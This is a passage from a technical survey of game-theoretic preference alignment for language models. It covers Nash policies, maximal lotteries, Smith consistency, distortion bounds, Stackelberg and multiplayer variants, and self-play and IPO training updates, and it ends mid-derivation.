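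Against an opponent that already plays the Nash policy, A, B and C each win half the time, so every policy is a best reply. Training against that opponent therefore doesn't push a learner towards the Nash probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11.

Brandt describes a simple process for approximating an equilibrium. Each member of a large population holds one response. In each round, two random members' responses are compared, and the member with the losing response adopts the winning one. Occasionally, a random member switches to a random response. After enough rounds, the shares of the population holding each response are close to an equilibrium with high probability. In the three-response game, they would hover around 36%, 27% and 36%.

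### From voting theory to language models

Germain Kreweras proposed choosing among candidates at random in this way in 1965. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) describes his version as majoritarian, meaning that it used only which candidate won each pair, not the size of the majority. In the three-response game, it would treat all three margins as equal and choose each response with probability one third. This equal mix loses to C 53.3% of the time.

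Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, used the vote counts themselves to build what he called a maximal lottery, which society likes at least as much as every other lottery. Political scientists, economists and computer scientists later rediscovered it several times, under names such as "the game theory method".

The idea reached machine learning through search engines. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues studied a system that shows users results from two rankings of web pages and learns from their clicks which ranking they prefer. Earlier work on such problems had mostly assumed that a Condorcet winner exists. They dropped that assumption and looked for a "von Neumann winner", a random choice among policies that beats or ties every policy in the class. They also let the best choice depend on context, such as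 the user's query, which corresponds to a language model's prompt.

Dudík and colleagues also measured how much mixing the solution involves. They took 136 ranking functions from a public dataset, simulated users' clicks, and drew more than a million preference tables of various sizes. The chance of a Condorcet winner fell quickly as the number of rankers grew. Even so, the von Neumann winner usually gave positive probability to only one or three rankers, and never to more than five. For random preference tables, by contrast, Brandt reports theoretical results in which maximal lotteries spread over half of the alternatives on average. The rankers' preferences evidently had much more structure than random ones. Whether the same holds for a language model's responses would have to be tested separately.

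### What the Nash policy guarantees, and what it doesn't

The Nash policy always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one, because a policy that sometimes gives anything else loses to the winner more than half the time. The Borda criterion does not always choose the Condorcet winner, as the earlier example of uneven attention showed. Fishburn also proved that the lottery never selects an alternative if another is at least as good for every voter and better for at least one, in which case the first is called Pareto dominated.

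When there is no Condorcet winner, the Nash policy can exclude the response that other criteria rank first. Dudík and colleagues construct an example with five options, in which the fourth has the most wins and the highest Borda score. It beats the second and third options 60% of the time and the fifth 75% of the time, but beats the first only 25% of the time. The Nash policy, also called the von Neumann winner, mixes the first three options equally and gives the fourth zero probability. This mix beats the fourth option only 51.7% of the time.

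Adding a clone of A, meaning an exact copy, to the three-response game doesn't change the Nash policy's probabilities for B (3/11) and C (4/11). A and its clone share the remaining 4/11 in any proportion. The Borda scores against a uniform opponent change to 47.5% for each A, 60% for B and 45% for C. B now comes first and C last, because B has two copies of A to beat. B also comes first under the Copeland criterion, since it beats both copies. Dudík and colleagues consider this sensitivity to clones a major drawback, since a large class of policies may contain many that behave identically.

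Protection against exact copies doesn't extend to near-copies. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can affect the lottery no matter how close they are to the original. Suppose X beats Z 51% of the time, so the Nash policy always gives X. Now add a paraphrase of X that beats X 51% of the time but loses to Z 51% of the time. The three form a cycle with equal margins, so Z's probability rises from zero to one third. Judges almost never treat a paraphrase as an exact copy, so this limit matters in practice.

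Adding a response that is not a clone can also raise the probability of a losing one. With only A and B, B beats A 90% of the time and the Nash policy never gives A. Adding C raises A's probability to 36%, because A is the only response that beats C. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) uses a similar example with three voters, in which a new option raises a losing option's probability from 0 to 1/3.

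If one policy is an equilibrium for two separate groups of annotators, it is also an equilibrium for the two groups combined, because its margin against any response in the combined group is a weighted average of its margins in the separate groups, neither of which is negative. Voting theorists call this property population-consistency. Swamy and colleagues consider it especially useful for developers who reuse preference datasets.

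In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig combined population-consistency with composition-consistency, a stronger form of the clone property. Composition-consistency also requires clones to divide their share of the probability as they would if they were the only options. They proved that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule with both properties, and that no deterministic rule has both. They present the theorem as one possible resolution of an eighteenth-century dispute, because maximal lotteries satisfy both population-consistency, which is characteristic of Borda's method, and Condorcet's criterion.

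Brandl and Brandt have since extended the proof to elections with a finite number of voters, assuming some mild background conditions and an unlimited number of possible alternatives. If the number of alternatives is limited, other rules can also qualify, but the lotteries they select are still approximately maximal.

The theorem also helps justify using plain win rates as payoffs. Brandl and Brandt consider a variant that cubes every margin before solving the game. This variant satisfies composition-consistency but not population-consistency. In the three-response game, it would change the probabilities to 41% for A, 17% for B and 41% for C. These arguments concern fair ways to combine votes, and critics dispute whether a language model should have the same goal.

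### Three groups of annotators

Munos and colleagues use another three-response example to argue that the Nash policy handles disagreement better than a reward model does. In this example, three groups of people each have one firm preference and are indifferent about the other pairs. Group 1 prefers y₂ to y₁, group 2 prefers y₁ to y₃, and group 3 prefers y₃ to y₂.

Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the groups' shares of the population. Everyone in group 1 votes for y₂ over y₁, and the rest split evenly, so y₂'s margin over y₁ is q₁. Similarly, y₁'s margin over y₃ is q₂, and y₃'s margin over y₂ is q₃. These preferences form a cycle, so by the rule for three responses, the Nash policy chooses y₁ with probability q₃, y₂ with probability q₂ and y₃ with probability q₁.

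| Group 1 | Groups 2 and 3 | Highest reward | Nash policy (y₁, y₂, y₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% each | y₁ | 35%, 35%, 30% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% each | Three-way tie | 33.3% each |
| 36% | 32% each | y₂ | 32%, 32%, 36% |

When group 1 is slightly smaller than the others, y₁ has the highest Borda score, and a policy that maximises reward always gives y₁, but it switches to always giving y₂ when group 1 is slightly larger. The Nash policy shifts by only a few percentage points between the two cases. Munos and colleagues conclude that the Nash policy is less sensitive to who is in the sample and better reflects the diversity of preferences.

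A KL penalty removes the jump and narrows the contrast between the two policies. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.05, the reward-trained policy's probability for y₁ falls gradually from 56% to 18% as group 1 grows from 30% to 36%. That 38-point drop is still much larger than the Nash policy's 3-point change.

The Nash policy also doesn't represent the groups in proportion to their size. Group 1's share sets the probability of y₃, the one response group 1 has no opinion about. If group 1 shrinks from 36% to 30%, y₂, the response it favours, becomes more likely.

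The movement is also smooth because this particular cycle has large margins. With only two responses, the Nash policy always gives the one that wins 50.1% of the time, and it switches entirely to the other if that figure drops to 49.9%. Cycles with small margins are unstable too. If three responses beat one another in a cycle 51% of the time, the Nash policy gives each with probability one third. Raising one of those win rates to 53% increases the probability of the response outside that comparison from 33% to 60%. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows the same sensitivity between two nearby mixes of a population, even though no majority changes direction, and proposes optimising for the worst case over a range of plausible mixes. A KL penalty also steadies the solution, but Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues note that the resulting equilibrium no longer guarantees a win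 rate of one half.

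## Is the Nash policy the right target?

The Nash policy guarantees that no other policy wins more than half of comparisons against it. Even people who accept that preferences can form cycles disagree about whether that guarantee is worth having, and some have proposed other targets.

### Random answers

In the three-response game, the Nash policy answers A, B and C with probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11, so two users who ask the same question get different answers about 66% of the time. A user who receives B could have received C, which the judge prefers to B 90% of the time. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) argues that such randomness can be undesirable where consistency and reliability are critical.

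A fixed answer would be consistent, but whichever one the model gave would lose to another in the cycle. C, for example, loses to A 80% of the time. Like the Nash policy, policies trained on a reward with a KL penalty are random. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, count the mixing as an advantage because it preserves some of the diversity in people's preferences. That argument is stronger for a poem than for a question about a drug dose. A judge who compares two single answers doesn't see what the model told other users, so the preference function cannot penalize inconsistency.

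*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) raises a related objection, that preparing for an adversarial opponent may be too pessimistic for fine-tuning a generative model, since users aren't trying to beat the model. But a guarantee against every opponent also holds against the policy that users would like most on average, which limits how much users can lose by getting the Nash policy instead.

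### Strength of preference

A win rate of 50% doesn't show how much people care. Halpern and colleagues point out that a 50–50 vote can come from an indifferent population or from one split evenly between strong, opposite preferences. The best policy for users might therefore differ from the one that wins the most comparisons.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how large the loss can be. In their model, each user gives every response a utility u between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β measures how sharply users distinguish responses. At β = 5, a user who gives one response a utility of 1 and another a utility of 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces,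 for the population that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the achievable average utility.

Noise in people's choices helps here because it carries some information about how strong their preferences are. Suppose 60% of users prefer X by 0.1 and 40% prefer Y by 0.9. If everyone always chose their favourite, X would get 60% of the votes. At β = 5, the first group's choices are close to random and the second group's are nearly certain, so X gets only 38% and Y, which has the higher average utility, wins. The worst-case distortion of any voting rule, even a randomised one, grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of responses when choices are noise-free, but it need not grow with that number when they are noisy.

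For the Nash policy, the distortion is exactly

D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. The upper bound has a short proof. The curve σ is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, and flattens further out. Let ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β be its average slope between 0 and β. Then for any user and any two responses,

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))) − 1/2 ≤ β(u(x)/4 − ℓ·u(y)).

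Now let x come from the Nash policy and y from the policy with the highest average utility, and average over users and responses. The left side becomes the Nash policy's win rate minus one half, which cannot be negative. So the Nash policy's average utility, divided by 4, is at least ℓ times the best possible average utility. This means the best possible average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's, and 1/(4ℓ) equals D(β).

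| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash policy | D(β) | D(β) |
| Reward-based (RLHF and DPO) | At least about β for large β, at most D(β)² | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least D(β) | At least D(β) |

According to the last row, no method can improve on the Nash policy's worst case if each user supplies only one comparison. For example, with β = 5, 20% of users might value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value that response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Every comparison then comes out at almost exactly 50–50, because the large group's mild preference balances the small group's strong one. The first response has an average utility of about 0.20 and the others about 0.08, but it can't be identified from the votes, so when there are many responses, a method can find it only by luck.

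Reward-based methods do worse when the comparison data differ from what the policy can produce. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*. In a version of their example with β = 5, 97% of users value these at 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 3% value them at 0, 1 and 0. Suppose *c* appears in the data about 148 times as often as either of the others, so that almost every comparison is against *c*. Because *b* beats *c* 3.6% of the time and *a* beats *c* only 3.2% of the time, *b* gets a higher reward than *a*, even though *a* beats *b* in 71% of direct comparisons.

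If the reference policy almost never gives c, the KL limit forces a choice between a and b. Reward-based training picks b, which has an average utility of 0.03, over a, which has 0.19. The Nash policy avoids this error because its objective uses the direct comparison of a and b. If the two responses in each pair are not drawn independently, the distortion of reward-based training can be unbounded at a fixed β.

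These results favour the Nash policy, but they depend on a worst case. The exponential example needs comparison data very unlike the reference policy's responses. When the data come from the reference policy, Gölz and colleagues establish only a lower bound of about β on the distortion of reward-based training. They also assume that utilities are comparable between people, that each user's choices fit Bradley–Terry, and that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. Even under these assumptions, the best possible guarantee at β = 10 is only a fifth of the achievable average utility. The KL version compares the Nash policy only with policies that stay at least as close to the reference.

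The Nash policy uses only pooled win rates, so asking each annotator for more comparisons would not improve its worst case. Other methods could use the extra information. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which, under some structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of people in the population. A developer could then optimise average utility or a more egalitarian measure directly.

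### Smith consistency and preference matching

The Smith set is the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that response. Suppose the three-response game gains a fourth response, D, which loses to each of the others 51% of the time. The Smith set is then A, B and C. A method is Smith consistent if its policy never gives a response outside the set.

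Liu, Long and colleagues proved that the Nash policy is Smith consistent when no two responses tie. Shi and colleagues then asked how much this result depends on using the win probability as the payoff. They replaced each probability t with Ψ(t) and found the exact conditions on Ψ under which the equilibrium keeps each property. The last two rows assume that Ψ is continuous at one half.

| Property of the equilibrium policy | Condition on Ψ |
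|---|---|
| Always gives a Condorcet winner if there is one | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) when t > 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) when t < 1/2 |
| Also mixes responses if there is no Condorcet winner | In addition, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) |
| Smith consistency | In addition, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) |

The equality in the last row makes the game symmetric, and symmetry is enough to keep the policy inside the Smith set. Suppose a policy sometimes gives a response from outside the set. Let its opponent be the same policy with those responses removed. The responses from inside the set tie with this opponent on average, while the outside ones lose to it. The policy therefore loses overall and cannot be the equilibrium. (If it gives only outside responses, any member of the set beats it.)

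Many payoffs meet these conditions, including the log-odds log(t/(1 − t)), which turns the game into a generalisation of ordinary reward training. The exact size of each preference therefore matters little for staying in the Smith set, but errors in a learned judge matter more. Shi and colleagues note that several pairwise models in use, including the one from Munos and colleagues, do not ensure that P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) sum to 1. Order bias can therefore make the policy lose Smith consistency, which is another reason to average the judge's outputs over both orders, though the judge must still pick the right winner in each pair.

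Preference matching is stricter because it requires the policy to reproduce the population's split. If 60% of people prefer X to Y, for example, the policy should give X 60% of the time. The ordinary Nash policy fails this requirement because it would always give X. Shi and colleagues prove that changing the payoff can't fix this, because no smooth, learnable payoff Ψ guarantees a unique equilibrium that matches the target, even if preferences follow Bradley–Terry.

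A small example shows the difficulty. Let g(t) = Ψ(t) − Ψ(1/2), so that a tie is worth zero. If an equilibrium policy is unique and gives every response some probability, its payoff must be the same against every response. Suppose X beats Z with probability t, and the policy should give X with probability t and Z with probability 1 − t. Its payoff is (1 − t)·g(1 − t) against X and t·g(t) against Z, so these must be equal. Now add X', which ties with X and also beats Z with probability t. The policy should give X, X' and Z in the ratio t : t : 1 − t. Up to a common factor, its payoff is still (1 − t)·g(1 − t) against X, but it is now 2t·g(t) against Z. Both equalities can hold only if t·g(t) = 2t·g(t), which means g(t) is zero. Every comparison is then worth the same, so every policy is an equilibrium.

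Matching is possible outside these games. In the first section's example, a reward-trained policy with a uniform reference and τ = 1 chose each of the three responses with probability exactly proportional to its Bradley–Terry strength. A developer who wants the model's answers to mirror the population therefore needs a different kind of objective from these games. The reward-based objective works only if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

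### Minorities without a cycle

The same 60–40 split raises a fairness objection, because the 40% who prefer Y never get it. Reward training without a KL penalty has the same effect. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, observe that conventional methods often favour more widely held opinions. They propose a policy that gives each group's preferred response in proportion to the group's estimated size and limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. No policy can both be proportional and always give the Condorcet winner, so they add a setting that moves smoothly between the two.

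Proportionality also satisfies fewer users when the model cannot tell who is asking. Always giving X satisfies 60% of users, while a 60–40 mix satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, because it often gives people the other group's answer. Under the mix, minority users go from never getting their preferred response to getting it 40% of the time, and majority users drop from 100% to 60%. Choosing between these outcomes is a moral decision that pairwise data can't settle.

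The conflict shrinks if the model can give different people different distributions of answers. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that show several answers side by side or choose a policy to suit the user's stated preferences, though they warn that personalisation can reinforce people's existing views. These approaches can still use pairwise preferences, but they require knowing who made each comparison, which the pooled preference function discards.

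### Letting one policy move first

Pásztor and colleagues replace simultaneous moves with a Stackelberg game, in which a Leader moves first and a Follower replies. The Leader policy π gives a response y, and the Follower policy ω receives both the prompt and y before giving its own response y'. The objective is

max over π of min over ω of E[P(y ≻ y') + τ_F · KL(ω ‖ ω_ref) − τ_L · KL(π ‖ π_ref)],

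where each player has its own reference policy and penalty strength.

Without the penalties, the Follower picks whichever response most often beats the Leader's response y. The Leader's best choice is then the response whose worst defeat has the smallest margin. In the three-response game, the Leader always answers C, and the Follower replies with A. The Leader no longer needs to randomise, but it loses the 50% guarantee.

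The Leader can even choose a response outside the Smith set. Suppose we add a response D that loses to A, B and C 51% of the time each. D's worst win rate is 49%, so the Leader would always answer D, even though it loses to every other response. The Nash policy would never answer D. One could defend D as the least objectionable answer, but that is a different standard from winning comparisons.

The Follower is useful when a user can reject an answer and ask again. Pásztor and colleagues consider three equally common types of annotator whose rankings form a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox. With independent draws from the Nash policy, a user gets their favourite response within two tries 56% of the time and within three tries 70%. A Follower that always replies to the previous answer moves around the cycle, which raises these figures to 67% and 100%.

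In their main experiment, they trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on preferences learned from HelpSteer2, a set of 11,826 human-annotated dialogues. They compared the resulting Leader and Follower with Nash-MD-PG, an algorithm that approximates the Nash policy, and RLOO, a reward-based method. The Leader practically tied with Nash-MD-PG, winning 50.3% of comparisons. The Follower beat Nash-MD-PG in 59.4% of comparisons, RLOO in 65.6% and its own Leader in 60.5%.

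The Follower needs a second generation for every answer, so part of its advantage could come from the extra attempt. But when Pásztor and colleagues prompted the Nash-trained model to improve its own answers, the revisions won only 49.3% of the time. The same Follower won 60% of comparisons when it revised the Nash-trained model's answers, so training for revision evidently matters.

Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave more mixed results. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the Leader and 44.6% for the Follower. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows verifiable instructions, the Leader improved from 67.5% to 71.7%, but the Follower fell to 61.9%. The starting model also did worse on IFEval in the Follower's role, possibly because the prompt is longer.

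Like Nash training, the method relies on an accurate preference function. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) uses a similar Leader and Follower to search for comparisons that the preference model gets wrong, so that people can label them.

### Several criteria at once

Judges often assess a response on several criteria, such as accuracy and tone, and then combine the verdicts into one number. Combining them can create cycles even when each criterion ranks the responses consistently, just as pooling voters' rankings can. It can also hide a serious weakness on one criterion. A Blackwell winner is a policy that does as well as possible on its worst criterion against its strongest opponent. It is named after David Blackwell, who studied games with several payoffs in 1956.

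Optimizing for the worst criterion removes the 50% guarantee. Suppose X always beats Y on accuracy and Y always beats X on tone. Against an opponent that always gives X, a policy that mixes the two equally wins only 25% of the time on accuracy, and no other mixture guarantees more than that. If the policy were chosen after the opponent and the criterion, it could copy the opponent and win 50%. Because the order of play matters, von Neumann's minimax theorem fails, and the self-play methods that rely on it lose their usual justification.

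Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, restrict the opponent to make the problem manageable. Their maximum entropy Blackwell winner solves, for each prompt,

max over π of min over k and π' of [P_k(π ≻ π') + τ · KL(π' ‖ π_ref)],

where P_k is the preference on criterion k. The KL term makes the opponent π' pay for moving away from the reference policy. A very large τ turns the opponent into the reference policy itself, and a very small one lets it play almost anything. The policy is therefore robust mainly against opponents near the reference, which is a weaker protection than the Nash policy offers on a single criterion.

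The penalty also gives the opponent an exact formula, which raises the probability of the reference responses that do best against π. Developers can therefore calculate the opponent's effect from samples without training a second model. For each prompt, the PROSPER algorithm finds the criterion on which the policy does worst and updates the policy to improve on it. The judge must give a separate verdict on every criterion, so the feedback takes more work to collect.

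Zhang and colleagues found in experiments with AI judges that using separate criteria reduced cycles but did not eliminate them. PROSPER outperformed all their baselines on instruction following and general chat, and they released trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

### More than two players

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, a paper accepted at the 2026 ICLR conference, argue that training against one opponent fails to capture varied annotators and criteria. Their method, MNPO, has n policies. Each policy π_i maximises

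E[P(y_i ≻ the other n − 1 responses)] − τ · KL(π_i ‖ π_ref).

Without the KL penalty, each policy wins 1/n of the time at the shared equilibrium. This objective needs a judge that can compare one response with a whole group. It also offers less protection than the two-player game, because with three or more players an equilibrium ensures only that no player gains by changing policy alone. Several opponents changing together could still push a player's win rate below 1/n.

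The training rule Wu and colleagues derive is simpler because it scores a response by its average pairwise win rate against the other players. This average equals the win rate against a single opponent that mixes their policies, and the two-player game already allows such mixtures. If all the players share one policy at equilibrium, that policy is the regularised two-player Nash policy, so the additional players change the path of training but not its target.

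The additional players are earlier versions of the model being trained, so developers must store those versions and run them on each training pair. Wu and colleagues started from Gemma-2-9B-it, an open model from Google, and trained it for three rounds. In the table, SPPO and INPO are earlier methods based on the two-player game, and GPT-5-mini was the judge.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
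|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.15 | 44.97 | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.35 | 45.63 | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 55.97 | 43.89 | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.09 | 48.03 | 6.95 |
| MNPO | 57.27 | 52.26 | 7.03 |

MNPO beat INPO by 4.2 points on Arena-Hard but only 1.2 on AlpacaEval. It also had the highest average on four mathematics and coding tests, at 48.1% against 47.3% for SPPO. That lead over SPPO comes entirely from the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, where MNPO solved one of the 30 problems (3.3%) and every other method scored zero.

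The experiment does not test whether more players help with cyclic preferences. The training signal came from ArmoRM, a reward model that gives each response a single score, so the preferences could not form a cycle. The gains more likely come from steadier training, which Wu and colleagues also expect from blending several past policies.

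## How does a comparison of two responses become a training signal for one?

A judge compares two responses, but training raises or lowers the probability of individual responses, so any method that aims at the Nash policy has to turn pairwise verdicts into a score for each response. The usual score is the response's win rate against a specified opponent. The methods differ in which opponent they use, how they estimate the score, and how they fit a neural network to it.

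### One score per response

For a single prompt, the win rate of a policy π against an opponent μ is a sum over all pairs of responses:

P(π ≻ μ) = Σ_y Σ_y' π(y) · μ(y') · P(y ≻ y').

With μ fixed, this is linear in π, and with π fixed, it is linear in μ. Collecting everything that multiplies π(y) gives

s_μ(y) = Σ_y' μ(y') · P(y ≻ y'), so that P(π ≻ μ) = Σ_y π(y) · s_μ(y).

The number s_μ(y) is the score of response y against μ. The last formula has the same form as the average reward in ordinary RLHF, so any algorithm that can maximise a reward can also maximise a win rate against a fixed opponent. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as ordinary reward training in which the reward is the win rate against a frozen reference policy.

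We can estimate the score s_μ(y) from a single comparison by drawing y' from μ, asking the judge to compare it with y, and recording 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses. The expected value of this outcome is s_μ(y), but a single outcome is a noisy estimate. In the three-response game from the previous sections, B scores 50% and C scores 53.3% against an equal mix of the three. The outcome of one comparison has a standard deviation of up to 0.5, 15 times the gap between the two scores.

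Scores that stay fixed do not capture the cycle in the preferences. C scores highest against the equal mix, so a policy trained fully on these scores would always answer C. If the developer keeps recomputing the scores and retraining, the best reply moves to A, then B, then back to C, as the earlier table of opponents showed. A method that switches completely to the best reply each time never settles, so practical methods change the policy a little and then update the scores.

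### One learner playing itself

Swamy and colleagues prove that training one model is enough to find the two-player equilibrium. Their method, self-play preference optimization (SPO), scores each response by its win rate against the learner's own current policy. This avoids training two models against each other, which would double the memory and bring in the instability of adversarial training.

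The theorem relies on no-regret learning algorithms. Suppose a learner chooses a policy p_t in each of T rounds and then incurs a loss. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single policy in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if, for any sequence of losses, its regret stays below a bound Reg(T) for which Reg(T)/T shrinks to zero as T grows. Examples include gradient descent and Hedge, which is the algorithm behind the exponential update described below.

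Let M(p, q) be the margin of p over q (wins minus losses), which changes sign when the players swap. In round t, let the loss of any policy p be −M(p, p_t). The bound then takes three steps:

1. The learner's own loss is −M(p_t, p_t) in every round. A policy has no margin over itself, so its total loss is zero.
2. Any fixed policy q would have had a total loss of −Σ_t M(q, p_t). Since the margin is linear, this equals −T · M(q, p̄), where p̄ is the average of the learner's T policies.
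3. The regret bound therefore gives T · M(q, p̄) ≤ Reg(T). No opponent has a margin over p̄ greater than Reg(T)/T.

Swamy and colleagues state the result as a gap of at most 2Reg(T)/T, where the gap is the sum of what each player could gain by switching. In terms of win rates, the strongest opponent beats p̄ at most 1/2 + Reg(T)/(2T) of the time. Their own proof begins with two learners that start from the same policy. By antisymmetry, both receive the same losses and make the same update, so by induction they stay identical in every round and only one is needed.

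The guarantee applies to the average of all the policies, and the final policy may behave quite differently. The bound is also loose at the scale of a language model. For a problem with H steps and |A| choices per step, Swamy and colleagues bound the gap by 8H√(log|A|/T) after T rounds. For a single choice among three options, the bound is 0.08 after 10,000 rounds. For a response of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, it falls below 1 only after about 184 million rounds. When one option clearly beats all the others, they prove that the gap shrinks faster, roughly as 1/T instead of 1/√T.

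Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks and small games, not on language models. In the test closest to the theory, three groups each had transitive preferences over three options, but their pooled preferences formed a cycle. The researchers varied the group sizes and calculated the exact equilibrium mixture each time. SPO found this mixture almost exactly. A method that learned a reward model usually gave one option nearly all the probability, even though it could keep collecting new comparisons.

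Maximising a fixed reward without a KL penalty usually drives the policy to a corner, but this failure comes more from scores that lag behind the policy than from the reward model itself. As an earlier section showed, a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to pairs from one policy ranks responses by their win rates against that policy. Swamy and colleagues therefore note that reward-based training might reach the equilibrium on average if developers refit the reward often enough on the current policy's responses.

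A second test used a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface, and the judge compared where two runs ended. A run lost to any run that ended in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it, so the preferences formed a cycle around the circle. The equilibrium spreads the end points evenly over all directions. During training, the robot's end points swept around full circles, which matches the equilibrium on average, but at any one moment the policy favoured a particular direction.

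When Swamy and colleagues flipped some of the verdicts at random, SPO did about as well as the reward-based method on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out some of the noise by pooling many comparisons, whereas SPO used the verdicts directly. Swamy and colleagues also found that freezing the reward model partway through training steadily hurt the reward-based method, so outdated scores cause trouble in ordinary reward training too.

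In practice, SPO keeps a queue of 10 to 100 recent runs and uses each run's win rate against the queue as its reward. A queue like this doesn't work for language models because responses to different prompts cannot be compared, so the model has to produce at least two responses to every prompt.

### The exponential-weights update

Taking a small step means improving the score without moving far from the current policy π_t. Write s_t for the scores against π_t. The new policy maximises

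Σ_y π(y) · s_t(y) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t),

where η is the step size. (Some papers use η for its inverse.) Setting the derivative for each response to zero, with the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η · s_t(y)) / Z_t,

where Z_t = Σ_y π_t(y) · exp(η · s_t(y)) rescales the total to 1. This is the Hedge update, and it has the same form as the solution of ordinary RLHF, with π_t in place of the reference policy and the win rate in place of the reward.

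In the three-response game, we start from an equal mix with η = 3. We can subtract one half from every score to simplify the calculation, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the result.

| Response | Probability | Score | exp(3 × (score − ½)) | New probability | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.3% | 46.7% | 0.905 | 30.1% | 47.7% |
| B | 33.3% | 50.0% | 1.000 | 33.2% | 47.3% |
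| C | 33.3% | 53.3% | 1.105 | 36.7% | 54.3% |

After one step, A and B have changed places in the ranking because C is now more common, which helps A and hurts B. A second step brings the shares of A, B and C to 27.9%, 30.5% and 41.5%, so C has already passed its equilibrium share of 36.4%.

Each exact step produces a policy that beats its predecessor, or ties with it if nothing changes. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, give a short proof. Keeping π_t would score exactly one half in the objective above, because a policy ties with itself and the KL term is zero. The maximum is at least as high, so

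P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ 1/2 + (1/η) · KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t).

In the worked example, the new policy beats the old one 50.2% of the time. Rosset and colleagues call this monotonic improvement, but it does not mean that the policy is moving steadily towards the equilibrium. The strongest opponent, which always answers C, beats the old policy (the equal mix) 53.3% of the time and the new one 54.3%. When preferences are cyclic, each policy in a sequence can beat the one before it while the sequence goes in a circle.

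Taking logarithms of the update gives the equation that most of the training losses try to satisfy:

log(π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)) = η · s_t(y) − log Z_t.

For a language model, neither term on the right can be computed directly, because the score is an average over all possible opposing responses and Z_t is a sum over all possible responses.

### Policy gradients

A policy gradient avoids Z_t by nudging the network's parameters in the right direction instead of solving for the new policy. Since the gradient of π(y) is π(y) times the gradient of log π(y), the gradient of the win rate against a fixed opponent μ is

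average over y from π of [ s_μ(y) · ∇log π(y) ].

The developer samples y from the current policy and y' from the opponent, and replaces s_μ(y) with the judge's verdict z, which is 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses. Subtracting a constant from z leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged, because probabilities sum to 1 and so the average of ∇log π(y) is zero, but a well-chosen constant reduces the noise. In self-play, the natural choice is one half, the average score of a policy against itself. A win then pushes the response's probability up by the same amount as a loss pushes it down.

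Adding the KL penalty toward the reference policy gives the update

(z − 1/2 − τ · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))) · ∇log π(y).

With τ = 0.05, the penalty cancels a win once the policy makes the response about 22,000 times as likely as the reference policy does. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the result of one comparison raises or lowers the probability of every token in the response, whether or not that token was a good choice.

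Munos and colleagues (2023) used this update in Nash-MD-PG, where the opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy. The mixture multiplies powers of the two probabilities and rescales the result. Sampling from it exactly would require a sum over all responses, so in practice the developer mixes the two models token by token, which is slow. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, left Nash-MD out of their language-model experiments because they estimated that each configuration would take around 1,000 GPU-hours, mainly because of this sampling.

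### IPO and the missing win rates

The update above changes the probability of only one response in each pair. Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both, and works from a fixed dataset. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, derive it from the objective

P(π ≻ μ) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

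where μ is the policy that produced the data. The solution is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(s_μ(y)/τ). Write f(y) for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another cancels the normalising constant, so the best policy satisfies

f(y) − f(y') = (s_μ(y) − s_μ(y')) / τ.

This still contains two win rates that nobody has measured. IPO does without them. For each pair with a winner y⁺ and a loser y⁻, it minimises

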